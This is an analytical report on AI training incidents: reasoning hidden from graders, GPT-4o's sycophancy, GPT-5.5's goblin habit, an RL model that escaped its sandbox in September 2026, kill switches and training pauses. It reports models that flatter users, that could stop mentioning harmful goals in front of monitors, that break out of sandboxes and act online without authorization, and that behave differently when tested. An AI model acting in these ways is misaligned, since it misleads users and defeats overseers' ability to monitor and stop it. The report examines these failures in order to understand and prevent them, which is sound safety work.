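OpenAI's result is consistent with Google's. In Google's run, a penalty for shortcuts put direct pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning, but it seems to have had little effect on their scores, and they scored only a small part of the training. RL has little to reinforce when a mention in the reasoning hardly changes the score.

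A small effect can still matter if it falls on something rare. Redwood Research gives an example in which the model writes about harmful goals, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. Since 1.5% of all attempts are affected, this would involve 15 attempts in every million. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too many.) The model might still learn to stop mentioning these goals. The average difference between graders would be too small to notice, and the general monitoring measure would not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be as open as before.

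The size of the run determines whether so few attempts are enough. As a rough upper limit, Redwood Research imagines 10 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, in which even a grader that reacted to the reasoning 1% of the time could have put pressure on 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more than in almost any published experiment on the subject. In all but one of OpenAI's own experiments, more samples were under pressure than for any of the released models. The experiments did not produce serious changes, but they did not test whether a model stops mentioning rare bad intentions.

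The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that OpenAI's accident had suppressed such mentions, and said that OpenAI's evidence had removed 80% of the extra concern about releasing the affected models. In the reviewer's example, a monitor would probably still catch the model if it tried to do something harmful, because the model would need to reason about the action. Research would suffer more, because developers would no longer see the early signs that a model had bad goals.

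Returning to a checkpoint from before the accident, or repeating the training, restores one model's reasoning but doesn't fix text the affected model has already written. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, so a later model could learn from that text to leave the same things out, even if no grader ever sees the later model's reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it either. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so a model trained to make its answers look good may start writing its reasoning to look good too. Redwood Research suspects this has a larger effect than the accidents. It guesses that Claude models put less of their thinking into written reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mainly because Claude models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answering.

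## GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.5's goblins: correcting a trait found late

Graders shape a model's answers as well as its reasoning, and a habit they accidentally reward can get through both training and testing. This has happened to OpenAI at least twice. In April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. A year later, GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins, and OpenAI added a written instruction to stop the habit.

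### A reward from users' ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o. Engineers first train a model to imitate good answers, then use RL with scores from several sources. They test many small changes separately and combine the promising ones into a single new version.

The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of the training data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

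Changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. In an invented example, the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, and two new signals each give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Make-up of the total reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% main reward, 20% one new signal | 0.74 | 0.66 |
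| 60% main reward, 20% each new signal | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With either signal alone, honesty still scores higher. With both, training favours flattery.

A 2023 study had already found that answers matching a user's stated view often got higher ratings, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes later experiments with 2,405 people, who preferred and trusted assistants that validated them. The validation also made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that an answer is good.

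### Good scores and uneasy testers

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. The company called this version HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

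The A/B test could not have been expected to catch the problem, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and training had just given that more weight.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release, and some of them said that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

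OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the managers had to weigh favourable numbers against the testers' impressions. They released HH, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

### Going back to the previous version

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025, and it reached all users on Friday. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Users also reported more serious cases, in which it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

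On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes every conversation, to reduce the flattery immediately. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found it "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account that followed on Friday.

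A company rolls back a released model by loading the old weights onto its servers and sending users' conversations to the old version. It doesn't have to train anything or know what caused the problem. OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the previous version, which it had already tested and run at full scale. It spent most of the 24 hours keeping ChatGPT stable for its 500 million weekly users.

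A rollback is fast, but it also removes whatever was good in the update. It leaves the training process unchanged, so the same rewards would produce the same flattery in the next version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the old version, called GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI described it as more balanced, which was true in comparison with HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have lost the gains in mathematics, science and coding that came with GG, so OpenAI stopped there.

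GG's successors remained the default until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They do not attribute these to HH, which was in service for less than a week. Withdrawing HH solved only the most visible part of the problem.

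### Where the goblins came from

The goblin habit built up over several models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to at least November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming, and no test score or training curve had shown any sign of trouble.

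After GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and this time the investigators found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, mentions of goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

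The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher. Nobody had decided to reward creature metaphors, which were probably an easy way to sound playful.

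That did not explain why other users were seeing goblins. The researchers tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. If mentions rose tenfold, for example, a rate of 1% with the prompt would become 10%, and a rate of 0.01% without it would become 0.1%. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but it changed weights that the model uses for every answer.

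The company then reused models' answers as training data. A search of this training data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. From these examples, the model learned to mention such creatures as part of ordinary good writing, and it did so more easily in the next round of RL.

This reuse can defeat a safeguard that works within a single run. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, for example, a penalty kept the model close to its starting point by limiting the best possible model to multiplying probabilities by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty's strength. Suppose that mentioning a goblin adds 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.1. One run can then multiply the odds of a goblin by at most e², or 7.4. But if the next model starts by imitating this one, the penalty keeps it close to a model that already has the habit. If one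 answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin at first, the rate could reach 0.07% after one round, 0.5% after two and 3.9% after three.

*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the case, points out that none of this required a model to plan for its successors. The habit passed from one model to the next through shared weights and recycled text, which would happen whether or not the model could reason about the habit.

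### When a habit spreads beyond its persona

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the spread in small models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. They trained the models to mention goblins under one system prompt and counted the mentions under others. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. On this account, the effects of training spread widely when it changes the default persona, but tend to stay within the trained persona when that persona is very different from the default.

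In one experiment they trained the habit under the default prompt, under a persona prompt, or under the default and then the persona.

| Training | Goblin rate under the persona prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training the model to mention goblins under the persona alone barely affected its answers to other prompts. Once the default persona also had the habit, the same training raised the rate of goblin mentions on other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's account of recycled answers, because imitating those answers outside the Nerdy personality would have given the default persona the habit and allowed later Nerdy training to spread it further. The experiment's training was far more concentrated than OpenAI's, with a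 goblin in every example, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain such habits. While the model trains under one prompt, an extra penalty discourages changes to its answers under the default prompt. When they taught the goblin habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the habit's average rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in the smaller model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in the larger. The habit stayed as strong as before under the training prompt. A developer can use the penalty without knowing which habit to look for, which would have helped OpenAI greatly.

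### An instruction in place of a restart

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the researchers found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality.

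Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions rather than restarting the model's training. The line began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and made an exception for creatures that were clearly relevant. Users found it before OpenAI had explained it. Techedt's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reproduces a post of 28 April by Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, who guessed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. OpenAI published its account the next day and included a command that starts Codex without the line, for anyone who wants the model to mention the creatures again.

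Restoring an older model would have helped little, because GPT-5.4 also had the habit and OpenAI would have lost GPT-5.5's improvements. A restart could probably have kept the pretrained weights, since the known causes lay in the later stages of training, but OpenAI would have had to repeat those stages and the tests that followed. That is a lot of work to remove a harmless figure of speech, though it might have been worthwhile if the habit had been dangerous.

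### Comparing the remedies

Developers who find an unwanted trait late have five main options.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an old version | About a day for GPT-4o, and all improvements since that version | As much of the trait as the old version had |
| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | All the training after that checkpoint, and new tests | None of the trait, if the checkpoint is early enough and the cause is gone |
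| Filter the training data | Little for the filter, but the model has to train on the new data | Whatever the model learned from examples that the filter missed |
| Train further against the trait | A short extra run and its side effects | Possibly a suppressed form that later training can revive |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | Almost nothing | The whole trait |

An instruction is quick to add, but it works only in products that include it, and only as well as the model follows it. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, which it then did 100% of the time. A system prompt telling it to refuse them cut the rate to 26.2%, which would be tolerable for mentions of goblins but not for help with crimes. Under the same prompt, the original model accepted none.

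Further training changes a model's weights but may not remove what the model has learned. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, note that developers can train a model to unlearn dangerous knowledge after pretraining, but that others can rapidly undo this with a little more training. Filtering the knowledge out of the pretraining text is harder to undo. For medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents. In their largest models, removing tokens set back learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would.

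These results concern knowledge, but GPT-5.5's goblin mentions are a habit of style. The model has to know what a goblin is, so a filter should remove only the needless mentions. No attacker is trying to restore the habit, but a later round of training could do so by accident if it used old answers.

How well a filter works also depends on how easy the trait is to recognize. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted five traits in a model with 8 billion weights by changing 5% of its training examples. One was a habit of weaving goblins into answers, and others included cheerfulness and overconfidence. They then tried four remedies during the last stage of training:

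- removing the tokens that expressed the trait;
- subtracting a score for the trait from the reward;
- adjusting the model's activations towards the trait during training, so that the weights had less reason to learn it;
- training with a prompt that asked for the trait, then leaving the prompt out afterwards.

All four methods reduced the traits considerably, but removing tokens was less reliable for broad traits that run through a whole answer. Filtering is therefore better suited to mentions of goblins than to flattery. Even for goblins, OpenAI had to look at how the model used each word, and it found that most of the model's mentions of frogs were legitimate.

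Inoculation prompting, the last of the four, sounds odd given that the Nerdy prompt also asked for playfulness and the habit spread anyway. Zhao and colleagues had mixed results with it. In a coding experiment, a prompt that openly allowed cheating during training reduced later cheating from 41.8% to 23.3% under the default prompt, but only from 49.8% to 42.7% under a prompt for programmers. Their own penalty reduced both rates to 0.2% or less.

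A company can also release a corrected version of a model instead of rolling back to an earlier one. Wu and colleagues report that the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and replaced it three days later, under the same name, with a version that was less prone to repeating itself. This keeps the improvements that a rollback would lose, but the developer first needs a correction that works.

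### Whether OpenAI should have foreseen it

Critics had good grounds for calling the flattery foreseeable. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* discussed badly specified rewards in December 2016. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and that Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, told them that some of the harm from chatbots trained to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's published rules for its models also discouraged sycophancy.

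Fiora (2026), in *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, goes further and argues that OpenAI repeatedly trains for surface results, such as users' approval, with too little attention to why the model produces them. Fiora later told readers to discount much of the essay, after a prediction that Anthropic's models were better in this respect had failed. A commenter added that OpenAI had the most users and press coverage, so its mistakes were more likely to come to light, and argued that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had been more sycophantic than any released version of GPT-4o without causing a comparable scandal. These points weaken the comparison between companies, but they do not excuse releasing GPT-4o without a test for a known problem.

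The goblins were harder to foresee, because nobody could have listed every word that a reward might favour. OpenAI could still have looked for unexpected changes by comparing how often each model uses every word. Suppose the share of answers mentioning "goblin" rises by 175%, from 1 in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000. In samples of 100,000 answers from each model, the counts would be 10 and about 28, but among 50,000 equally rare words, around a hundred would show such a gap by chance. With a million answers from each model, the counts would be 100 and 275, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

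Wu and colleagues explain that a test for sycophancy has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. Counting words of praise would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because praise is sometimes deserved. Anthropic now makes this comparison in about 4,000 automated investigations of each model and scores the results from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, and its predecessor averaged 1.77.

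After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. Volunteers would be able to try some models early. The goblin investigation led to new tools for auditing a model's behaviour and tracing a problem to its source. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's staff did recognize the trait during testing, but by then the model had already learned it.

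## OpenAI's run of 20 September 2026: two and a half hours from alarm to stop

On Sunday 20 September 2026, OpenAI had minutes to respond after a model in RL training made outside contact that its sandbox should have prevented. In earlier incidents, it had days to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o and months to trace GPT-5.5's goblins.

The times in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) come from an incident report that OpenAI published five days later. An alert went out about 12 minutes after the first successful contact, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

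### The 30-minute rule

A month earlier, OpenAI had written a rule that the three teams receiving such an alert should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If both steps take the full time, the pause comes about an hour after detection.

On 20 September the alert came well within its time limit. Counting from the alert, the teams should have paused the run about 42 minutes after the first contact, but it ended about 160 minutes after that contact.

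The rule sensibly lets staff pause the run when they are in doubt, without having to show that the model is doing harm.

But under the August wording, OpenAI's teams "are expected to pause the activity", so the run continues past 30 minutes unless someone acts. A timer could instead halt the run after 30 minutes unless someone had recorded that the alarm was false. A missed message or an argument between teams would then lead to a pause rather than more training.

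### Why neither safeguard worked

Press accounts of the incident report do not explain why the automatic stop failed, or why nobody paused the run at the deadline. One clue is in an AI-written article from Forkast, which quotes OpenAI as saying that staff stopped the run by hand "when this was resolved". If "this" means the failed shutdown, staff may have spent two and a half hours getting a stop command to work. If it means the question of whether the alarm was real, they may have had a working command all along and taken that long to decide to use it, a delay that a better command would not fix.

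Staff may also have given the alert a lower priority than the one that triggers the 30-minute rule, or thought the software had already stopped the run. The weekend may have slowed the response too. In many on-call systems, acknowledging an alert keeps it from going to anyone else, so one person can end up with a decision intended for three teams.

Two safeguards protect less than they seem to if people rely on one of them. Suppose the automatic stop fails one time in 20 and staff miss their deadline one time in 20. If the failures are unrelated, both happen only one time in 400. But if staff tend to assume that the software has worked, they might miss the deadline half the time when it has failed. Both safeguards would then fail one time in 40, ten times as often. A check that the run has actually stopped, one of the parts missing from OpenAI's 2019 run, would correct that assumption.

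The automatic stop may also have been new or incomplete. Earlier in September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that OpenAI's goal was to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which suggests it was still building at least some of them. OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face in July. The quick alarm on 20 September makes that claim more believable, but the page would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it.

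According to Forkast, OpenAI found in its review of the incident that the model had made other attempts at the same kind of contact without setting off an alarm. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the contact. These strengthen the sandbox, but OpenAI would still need a reliable way to stop a run that got past them.

### Why OpenAI gave up the model

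OpenAI wrote in its report, "We will not resume training this particular model." It plans a fresh run with additional alignment improvements, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the weights were damaged. After closing the gap in the sandbox, OpenAI could have loaded the latest checkpoint and continued, as Meta did after hundreds of hardware failures. It could also have rolled back to a checkpoint from before 20 September. Either option would have preserved far more of the training than starting over.

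A rollback helps only if the earlier checkpoint is free of the problem, and here that was hard to establish. The model's weights at its first contact were the product of all its training up to then, so a checkpoint saved an hour earlier would contain nearly the same weights and probably much the same tendency to get around restrictions. Engineers would have to go back to before the tendency developed, but they didn't know when that was, because it doesn't appear on a curve as a loss spike does. The first successful contact shows when the model found a way out, but it may have been trying for some time before that. The alarm is an even poorer guide, because the monitoring missed some attempts.

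OpenAI could have tested old checkpoints by giving each one similar tasks in a secure environment and counting how often it tried to get out. But rare behaviour takes many tests to find. If a checkpoint tries to get out in one task out of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 tests will show nothing, and it takes about 3,000 tests to bring that chance down to 5%. At the same rate, an RL run with a million task attempts would include about a thousand in which the model tried to get out. This method also relies on the model behaving the same way when it can tell that it is being tested, which developers can no longer take for granted.

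Another reason for doubt is that the preference for the grader in OpenAI's o3 grew gradually during RL. If the tendency to get around restrictions grew in the same way, no single checkpoint would separate a good model from a bad one, and developers would have to decide how much of the tendency to accept.

A fresh run avoids that decision because it uses none of the abandoned run's weights. It is the most expensive remedy, but it requires the least knowledge of what the model has learned and when. OpenAI's choice suggests that the company did not trust any of the run's checkpoints enough to build on them. Some may still have been good, and OpenAI may have judged that finding one would take longer than starting again.

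How much OpenAI will have to repeat depends on where the new run begins. Forkast describes it as a restart from scratch, but OpenAI could reuse the pretrained base model. That would be safe only if the tendency came from the RL, because a tendency learned from the pretraining text would still be in the base model.

Starting again also does little good if the training stays the same. Since July, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents it was testing took unauthorized actions across the internet (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). With so many cases, the cause is probably something common to the models' training rather than one unlucky run, so the same training could easily produce another model with the same tendency. Forkast reports that OpenAI has promised "more comprehensive misalignment interventions" but has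 not specified them, so outsiders can't yet judge whether they will work.

A cheaper option would have been to keep the model and train it further against such behaviour. But such training can teach a model either to stop the behaviour or only to avoid what the monitoring catches, and both would reduce the number of alarms. Because a review had already found attempts that the monitoring missed, fewer alarms would have been weak evidence that the behaviour had stopped.

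A developer can abandon a model's training without deleting the model. Researchers could test its checkpoints one by one to find out when the tendency appeared and what the training included at that point. The text the model produced is more of a risk, because recycled text helped the goblins spread. OpenAI would have to keep this model's transcripts out of later training data.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused the other training of its most capable models and had resumed it by late October.

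### A central stop system

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, including RL runs, model tests and data processing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), outlines how the central system stops a job. A job needs permission each time it requests output from a model. Once the central system has marked the job as stopped, the software that runs the model rejects its next request. An RL run then can't learn much more, because it soon has no new attempts to score. Ordinary pretraining would continue, because it uses stored text and doesn't request output from the model. That matters less for containment, since a model that produces no output can't use tools or contact anyone.

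The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions. The software reuses these for a short time instead of checking every request with the central system, so a job can continue after someone has decided to stop it. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

More frequent checks put more load on the central system. If 10,000 copies of a model each renewed their permission every 35 seconds, the system would have to handle about 290 requests a second, compared with 10,000 a second if they renewed it every second.

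The new design is fail-closed. If the central system breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is restored. On 20 September the automatic stop failed and the run carried on, as it would in a fail-open system. Under the new design, a model would gain nothing by disabling the switch, because that would cut off its own output. However, one breakdown can halt every job that depends on the system. The system already covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

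The new system would have saved more than two hours on 20 September if staff had decided to stop the run but could not, and almost nothing if they were still deciding. The table compares the delays, assuming that the system works as OpenAI describes.

| How the decision is made | Time from alert to stop |
|---|---|
| As on 20 September, without the central system | About 150 minutes |
| Staff take the full 30 minutes, then use the central system | 30 minutes 35 seconds |
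| Software decides immediately and uses the central system | 35 seconds |

In the second case, deciding takes 98% of the time. A faster switch would barely change the total, so the important questions are who decides and on what evidence.

OpenAI has partly answered the first of these. 凤凰网 reports that, depending on the level of risk, the monitoring can alert staff or pause a job itself. That leaves open how serious a warning sign has to be before the software acts alone, who can overrule it, and who can let the job continue. The researchers whose run has stopped know it best, but they also have the most to lose from a delay, so it matters whether they have a say in restarting it.

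If staff can stop a run quickly and resume it later, it is reasonable to pause first and investigate afterwards. They could still take 30 minutes to look into an alert, but the model would be idle meanwhile. A run with 20 false alarms a month, each pausing it for 30 minutes, would lose 10 hours, or 1.4% of its time.

Getting the evidence is a harder problem, because a switch is no use against misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, 10 times each. The monitoring caught 8 of them every time and missed 20 every time. Anthropic designed these attacks specially, so the results don't show how often monitoring would miss misbehaviour in an ordinary run. But for the half that the monitoring always missed, being able to stop in 35 seconds instead of two hours would have made no difference.

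### Who could make a company stop

On 20 September, the only people known to have been able to stop the run worked for OpenAI. Several American proposals would require companies to maintain a kill switch, and some would let officials order its use. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why one switch would not be enough.

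They distinguish levels of intervention, from the chips and buildings that a model needs to the software and network connections through which it acts. Each level has an owner who can technically carry out a stop, and who may not be the company that developed the model. At each level, the action can be narrow or broad, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre, or blocking one internet address or many. Broad actions cause more disruption for others who depend on the same equipment.

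The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a public chatbot, the company can close the account. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, several owners may have to act together. Before issuing an order, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest, officials should know:

- where the incident is coming from;
- which action would stop it with the least disruption;
- who controls the means of stopping it, and how to reach them;
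- how they will verify that it has worked.

The first three questions were fairly easy to answer for the September run. The model was in one of OpenAI's training runs, ending that run was the narrowest way to stop the model, and OpenAI controlled the run. Verification was the weak point, because the run was still going after it should have stopped.

A switch in the hardware would work on any training run, because it would not depend on what the chips were calculating. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, proposed chips that work only with valid authorization, Axios reports. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a similar arrangement, in which each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. Both designs are fail-closed, but on a far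 larger scale than OpenAI's system. If hospitals and banks used the same kind of chip, a fault in the signal could halt their computing along with the dangerous run. Countries with access to such chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them.

### Two bills and a state order

The latest reports on these measures date from mid-November. Neither bill had been reported as law by then, and Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill-switch requirements as proposals. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

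| Measure | Who could order a stop | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The US secretary of homeland security | In committee in mid-September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The companies themselves | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| California's executive order | Not stated in press reports | Signed on 18 September, with a switch still to be developed |

It is unclear whether any of these measures would apply to a training run. Hall writes that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their "products". The September model was an internal research model, which is not a product in the usual sense. Stan writes that the secretary could act against a dangerous "system", a broader term that could include a model in training. The answer depends on the bill's definitions. Stan's accounts of Senator John Kennedy's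 AI Emergency Button Act and of the California order leave the same question open, although the order refers to frontier models, which could include unreleased ones.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. A common objection is that a large model can't be shut down from one place. It runs in data centres around the world, set up so that no single failure can bring the service down, and its developer may not control them all. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, told Hall that a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible, but that a local one, done by unplugging a cable, could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

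Vermeer's reply is stronger for training runs than for released models. Copies of a released model run independently, so if one fails, the others continue. A conventional training run can halt when a single chip breaks. Newer systems can continue with part of the cluster, so they are less likely to stop by accident, but the developer still knows which machines they use.

A more serious difficulty is that the secretary would usually know less than the company's staff, and Nitzberg points out that people may have to decide on a stop before they have all the information. The public learned of the September incident five days after it ended. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. An official who depends on reports this late can't stop an incident that lasts two and a half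 hours.

The power could still be useful when a company knows about a danger and refuses to stop. A large run lasts weeks or months, which leaves time for an official to examine the evidence and issue an order. For faster incidents, the law would have to rely on the company to use its own switch and require it to report the alarm at once.

Kennedy's bill would leave companies in control of the switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked it when Kennedy introduced it in September. The bill's obvious weakness is that companies have reasons not to use a switch, since a shutdown disrupts their work and lets competitors catch up. Vermeer doubts that they have enough incentive to use one even where it is easy to build.

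Companies can limit the influence of commercial pressure by deciding in advance when to stop a run. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is useless unless a company has already worked out how it will respond when something goes wrong. OpenAI's 30-minute rule was an attempt at this, but in its first known test the run continued for two hours past the deadline. OpenAI then gave up the model and paused its most capable training without any public order to do so. Both decisions were expensive, so companies do not always give in to the pressure to continue. A law could strengthen the incentive to stop on time by penalizing a company that misses its own deadline.

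Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's order two days before the September run. Stan reports that it asks state officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models, with regular tests. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, considers the idea of a single switch "reductive" because AI systems depend on so many connected technologies. Kahana suggests treating a kill switch as a collection of measures that can stop a system, isolate it or safely reduce what it can do. This is close to CSET's levels, and state officials could plan for several measures at once.

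Regular checks may be the most useful part of the order. OpenAI expected its automatic stop to work and learned during a real incident that it did not. A company could stop a real run once a month, without warning the team, and measure how long the model kept producing output. If each drill took half an hour, the run would lose six hours a year, less than 0.1% of its time. Starting the drill with a simulated alert, rather than an order to stop, would also test whether the staff on duty decide to stop the run in time.

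## The training pauses of 2026: who stopped what, and what it took to resume

Stopping one run, as OpenAI's staff did on 20 September, is an operational decision. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also suspended or postponed whole categories of training for safety reasons. None of these pauses stopped all of a company's work, and they differed a good deal in scope and in what had to happen before training could continue.

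| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What it took to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL on models meant for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | RL on the latest of these models | Two weeks from late July | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The same attack, and fears about a new model's hacking ability | One planned run | No reported start by early December | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs and tests |
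| OpenAI's work on Astra and hacking | The new model's possible "critical" hacking ability | Jobs that did not meet stricter security rules | Different for each job | Moving the job to a more secure environment |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL | Unauthorized actions by its models in security tests | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Manual review or better monitoring |
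| OpenAI's second pause | The run of 20 September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A confirmed repair and more attempts to break the sandbox |
| Anthropic's next pretraining | No incident | The start of the run | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the weights and better alignment |

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. Sam Altman soon said the attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Details followed on 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more of the company's work. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any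 development over safety concerns.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this as a pause in "frontier training efforts", which sounds broader than what OpenAI announced. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on models meant for release, but continued smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on customer products. It did not mention any halt to pretraining.

OpenAI separately restricted Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for dangerous capabilities, required it to slow development of a model at the critical level until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI applied the rule without waiting for proof that Astra had reached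 that level, which is sensible because the tests that would settle the question are themselves risky if the model is dangerous.

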